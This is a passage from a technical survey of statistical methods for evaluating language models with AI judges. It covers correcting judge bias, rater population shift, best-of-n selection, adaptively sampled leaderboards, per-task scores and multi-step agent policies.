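Suppose people would accept 70% of the unrated responses but accepted only 50% of the rated ones, because annoyed users rate more often. In both groups, the judge approves 80% of the responses that people would accept and 30% of the others, so it approves 65% of the unrated responses and 55% of the rated ones. The PPI estimate of acceptance among the unrated responses is 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.60, and averaging the curve $E[Y\mid A]$ over them gives 0.55. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is the solution of $0.65 = 0.8\theta + 0.3(1-\theta)$, which is 0.70, the true rate.

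Landesberg and Narayan found the same pattern when they changed the share of positive labels in the calibration sample from about half to 30% or 70%. Their own estimate moved by 0.14 in the direction of the change, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed within 0.007 of the truth on average. However, when the samples matched, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were nine times as wide as theirs. The Rogan–Gladen method also requires the judge's error rates to be the same in both samples. This fails if, for example, annoyed users mostly rate long answers, which the judge overrates.

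### Raters who differ from the people who matter

A developer's raters may also be young crowdworkers when its users are mostly older, and raters may skip unpleasant conversations. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) estimate the average rating in a target population from ratings collected in a different one. They ask a language model to rate each response as a person with given characteristics would, and add this "persona rating" to the features in the outcome model.

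Let W be the characteristics of the rater and the conversation. The estimate averages $\hat m$ over the target population and adds the residuals from the source population, each multiplied by a weight

$$\alpha(W) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(W)}{p_{\text{source}}(W)\,\pi(W)},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that a rater completes the rating. The bias depends on the product of the errors in $\hat m$ and $\hat\alpha$. A bad persona rating makes $\hat m$ less accurate but doesn't otherwise harm the estimate.

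Estimating two densities and a probability and then dividing them is unstable, so Guerdan and colleagues estimate the weight directly by choosing the function $\beta$ that minimises

$$E_{\text{source}}[C\,\beta(W)^2] - 2\,E_{\text{target}}[\beta(W)],$$

where C is 1 if the rater finished. For a given W the loss is $p_{\text{source}}\pi\beta^2 - 2p_{\text{target}}\beta$, which is smallest when $\beta$ equals $\alpha$. Nobody has to know any of the three ingredients.

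They tested this on DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that people rated for harm, using 300 conversations with 25 ratings each. They made the source and target differ in the raters' demographics and in the kinds of harm, and removed some ratings to imitate dropout. A second test used conversations from the PRISM dataset, with ratings from GPT-5 instead of people. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the true average, over all conditions.

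| Method | DICES (human ratings) | PRISM (GPT-5 ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the ratings | 0% | 0% |
| PPI++ | 1% | 0% |
| PPI with a flexible outcome model | 40% | 66% |
| Doubly robust, weight built from separate estimates | 32% | 82% |
| Doubly robust, weight estimated directly | 86% | 93% |

On the human data, double robustness alone did not help. With weights built in the usual way, the doubly robust method did worse than a method that ignores the shift, and even the best method's coverage was below 95%. In most of these runs, the persona ratings were the human ratings with noise added. Real persona ratings correlated less with people's ratings, at 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-4o-mini, but they still gave much better coverage than the same ratings did with the flexible version of PPI. All of this assumes that W explains any difference between the two populations. If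 older users judge the same conversation differently for reasons that the recorded characteristics miss, the weights can't correct for that difference.

### The value of a selection rule

Developers also use judges to choose among responses. In best-of-n selection, a system generates n responses to a prompt and shows the user the one with the highest judge score. This selection rule is a policy, and its value is the average quality of the chosen responses.

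Landesberg (2026) measured this in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four responses each and GPT-5 as the judge. The judge's scores correlated 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Two responses to the same prompt got the same score about two thirds of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring response achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice. No increasing calibration curve can raise this figure, because such a curve doesn't change which response has the highest score.

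Landesberg then asked how well one could estimate that 21% using the augmented estimator with labels on only a random subset of the prompts.

| Prompts with labels | Estimated share of the possible improvement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.0% | 18.8% to 23.2% |
| 50% | 20.0% | 17.0% to 23.0% |
| 25% | 22.2% | 18.1% to 26.2% |
| 10% | 23.2% | 17.3% to 29.1% |

The estimates are reliable, and 492 labelled prompts were enough to show that the judge is only slightly better than chance. This is mostly due to random sampling. The correction helped less, narrowing the last interval to about 12 points from the 14 or so expected from the number of labelled prompts alone. Landesberg takes the reference labels from an earlier dataset without saying who assigned them. The prompts and systems match those of *Causal Judge Evaluation*, so a model may well have assigned the labels.

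Labelling more of the prompts where the judge seemed unsure, with its top two scores close together, raised the variance by 20% when a quarter of the prompts were labelled and doubled it when half were. An ideal allocation would have cut the variance by 45% and 77% respectively, but it requires knowing the labels in advance, and the spread of this judge's scores predicted only 2.5% of the variation in its squared errors.

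### Comparisons chosen as the votes come in

Public leaderboards use the votes so far to help select which models to compare next. They may favour close contests, new models or models that users like. The rankings are still uncertain. In October 2026, the confidence set for the top model's rank on Arena's mathematics leaderboard ran from 1 to 29, as Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*.

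Choosing comparisons this way can bias the scores. Leaderboards usually fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model one score. If people's preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, no set of scores matches every pair, and the fit gives the most weight to the pairs that the platform compared most often. The ranking can then depend on how the platform chooses pairs, even with unlimited votes.

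PP-Rank, a method from Sargent and colleagues, divides each vote's contribution by the probability that the platform had of choosing that pair of models at that moment, which is known because the platform set it. As in PPI++, the method then adds a correction from the votes to the judge's predictions on prompts without votes, with a weight $\lambda$ for each pair of models chosen to minimise the variance of the scores. Later votes depend on earlier ones, so the usual theory for independent data doesn't apply. Sargent and colleagues instead prove that the estimate is approximately normal by treating the votes as a sequence in which each new correction has mean zero given the past.

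They simulated 10,000 votes on ten models, using real prompts and responses but a reward model in place of people. The platform chose a pair of models at random 10% of the time and otherwise followed one of four rules. The table shows the lowest coverage of nominal 90% intervals for the score differences between models.

| Rule for the other 90% of comparisons | Votes only, unweighted | PPI++ | Votes only, weighted | PP-Rank |
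|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among the current top five | 40% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Closest scores | 50% | 0% | 87% | 88% |
| Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 86% | 88% | 87% |
| Based on Arena's 2025 rule | 72% | 17% | 88% | 88% |

Weighting by the known probabilities restored the coverage. Adding the judge then lowered the mean squared error of the scores by 30% to 36% compared with weighted votes alone. Uniform sampling certified the best model in 38% of trials. Sampling designed to identify the best model raised this to 52%, and adding the judge raised it to 74%.

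The weights shrink when the judge is poor. In a separate simulation with four models, the average weight approached one for a perfect judge and zero for an uninformative judge whose average win rates reversed the true ranking. When the weights are near zero, PP-Rank relies on the weighted votes, so in large samples the judge can't increase the overall variance. The main experiment used one weight for all pairs, so it doesn't show how much separate weights help when a judge is good at some comparisons and bad at others.

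A good judge can also save money, because it lets the platform make fewer random comparisons between expensive models at the same precision. The saving was 53% with a perfect judge, 14% with one halfway between perfect and uninformative, and 0.2% with the uninformative one. But the platform can't stop making random comparisons entirely. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the probability of choosing a pair falls to zero, no well-behaved estimator of that pair's win rate converges at the $n^{-1/2}$ rate, because a judge can't predict the noise in individual votes.

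### Scores for each kind of task

A model may be good at code and bad at poetry, which an overall average doesn't show. The target is then the model's average value on each type of task, and the simplest estimate is the average of the pseudo-outcomes within that type. If 1,000 ratings are spread evenly over 20 types, each average uses 50 ratings, so its standard error is about 4.5 times that of the overall average.

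Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion*, reduce the noise by assuming that a few underlying abilities, such as reasoning or following instructions, explain most of the differences in scores. They arrange the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each type of task. With 50 models and 20 types of task, the table has 1,000 entries, but if three abilities determine every entry, about 200 numbers are enough to describe the table. Votes about coding then also help to estimate a model's score in mathematics.

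Their estimator starts from a fitted table and corrects it with the votes. A vote is a yes or no, while the table contains scores, so they divide each vote's residual by $\sigma'(\eta) = \sigma(\eta)(1-\sigma(\eta))$, the rate at which the win probability $\sigma(\eta)$ changes with the score difference $\eta$. In effect each vote yields a pseudo-outcome for the score difference,

$$\hat\eta + \frac{Y - \sigma(\hat\eta)}{\sigma'(\hat\eta)}.$$

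A Taylor expansion shows that the mean of the pseudo-outcome has a second-order error of about $\tfrac12(1-2\sigma(\hat\eta))(\eta-\hat\eta)^2$. If the true difference $\eta$ is 1 and the fitted difference $\hat\eta$ is 1.3, the pseudo-outcome averages 0.975. Dividing by $\sigma'$ also makes the pseudo-outcome noisy for lopsided pairs, because $\sigma'$ is only 0.0475 when one model wins 95% of the time, compared with 0.25 for an even match.

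The full method also weights votes by how often the platform samples each comparison, and gives confidence intervals for quantities such as one model's win rate over another on coding. These intervals depend on the assumption that a few shared abilities explain how models perform across tasks. If a developer has trained a model for one narrow task, the fitted table may understate the model's strength there, and the correction won't fully fix this because it relies on the same assumption.

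### Several decisions in a row

An AI agent that repairs software makes many decisions, and an early one affects what it can do later. Let $X_t$ be everything known before decision $D_t$, and $Y_t$ the reward at step t, such as a person's rating of that step. The value of following a policy $\pi$ from step t on is

$$V_t(X_t) = \sum_d \pi(d\mid X_t)\,Q_t(X_t,d), \qquad Q_t(X_t,D_t) = E[\,Y_t + V_{t+1}(X_{t+1}) \mid X_t,D_t\,].$$

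The Q-function is the expected total reward if the agent takes decision $D_t$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Fitted Q-iteration estimates it backwards from the last step. The analyst regresses the last reward on the last state and decision, computes $\hat V$ for that step, adds it to the reward one step earlier, regresses that sum on the earlier state and decision, and repeats this until the first step. Errors in each regression carry over into all the later ones. If each regression adds an overestimate of 0.05, the estimated value at the first of ten steps is 0.5 too high.

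The orthogonal version replaces $\hat V_{t+1}$ in each regression with a pseudo-outcome. Suppose the logged decisions came from another policy, b, and let $\rho_t = \pi(D_t\mid X_t)/b(D_t\mid X_t)$. Then

$$\hat\phi_t = \hat V_t(X_t) + \hat\rho_t\,\big\{Y_t + \hat\phi_{t+1} - \hat Q_t(X_t,D_t)\big\},$$

with $\hat\phi = 0$ after the last step. This is the augmented outcome again, with $\hat\rho_t$ in place of $L/\hat e$ and everything that follows the decision in place of the rating. Writing $\delta_t = \hat Q_t - Q_t$ and $B_t$ for the bias of $\hat\phi_t$, the same algebra as before gives

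$$B_t = E[(\rho_t - \hat\rho_t)\,\delta_t \mid X_t] + E[\hat\rho_t\,B_{t+1} \mid X_t].$$

Biases still add up over the steps, but each step's bias is now the product of the error in $\hat Q$ and the error in the ratios. If these errors are 0.05 and 0.1, each step adds at most about 0.005, or 0.05 over ten steps. If the developer recorded the logging probabilities, the ratios are exact and the pseudo-outcomes have no bias. Recording them is realistic when the decision is which of several tools to use, but much less so when the decision is a whole paragraph of text.

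The drawback is higher variance, because the correction for a late step is multiplied by all the earlier ratios. If the logged choices were made at random between two options and the new policy always picks one particular option, each ratio is 2 or 0. After ten steps, the product is 1,024 for one sequence in 1,024 and zero for the rest, so only about ten of 10,000 logged sequences contribute to the last correction.

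The DRQ-learner, an orthogonal method for estimating Q-functions, is designed for long sequences. It assumes that the current state contains everything relevant about the past, which lets it replace the product with a ratio of how often the two policies reach a given state and decision. That ratio is another nuisance function, and the remaining bias again involves products of errors. The weights no longer have to grow with every step, but they are still large for states that the old policy seldom reached.

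Errors in $\hat Q$ again have a first-order effect when the goal is to find the best policy rather than evaluate a given one, because fitted Q-iteration then takes the maximum of $\hat Q$ over the options at each step. If two options are equally good and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the larger estimate is too high by 0.056 on average. Over ten steps, this bias can add up to more than 0.5. The orthogonal correction doesn't remove it, because the maximum isn't differentiable where options tie.

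None of the studies in this section applied these sequential methods to human judgements. All the evaluations above concern single responses, and Landesberg and Narayan mention agents that act over several steps only as future work.
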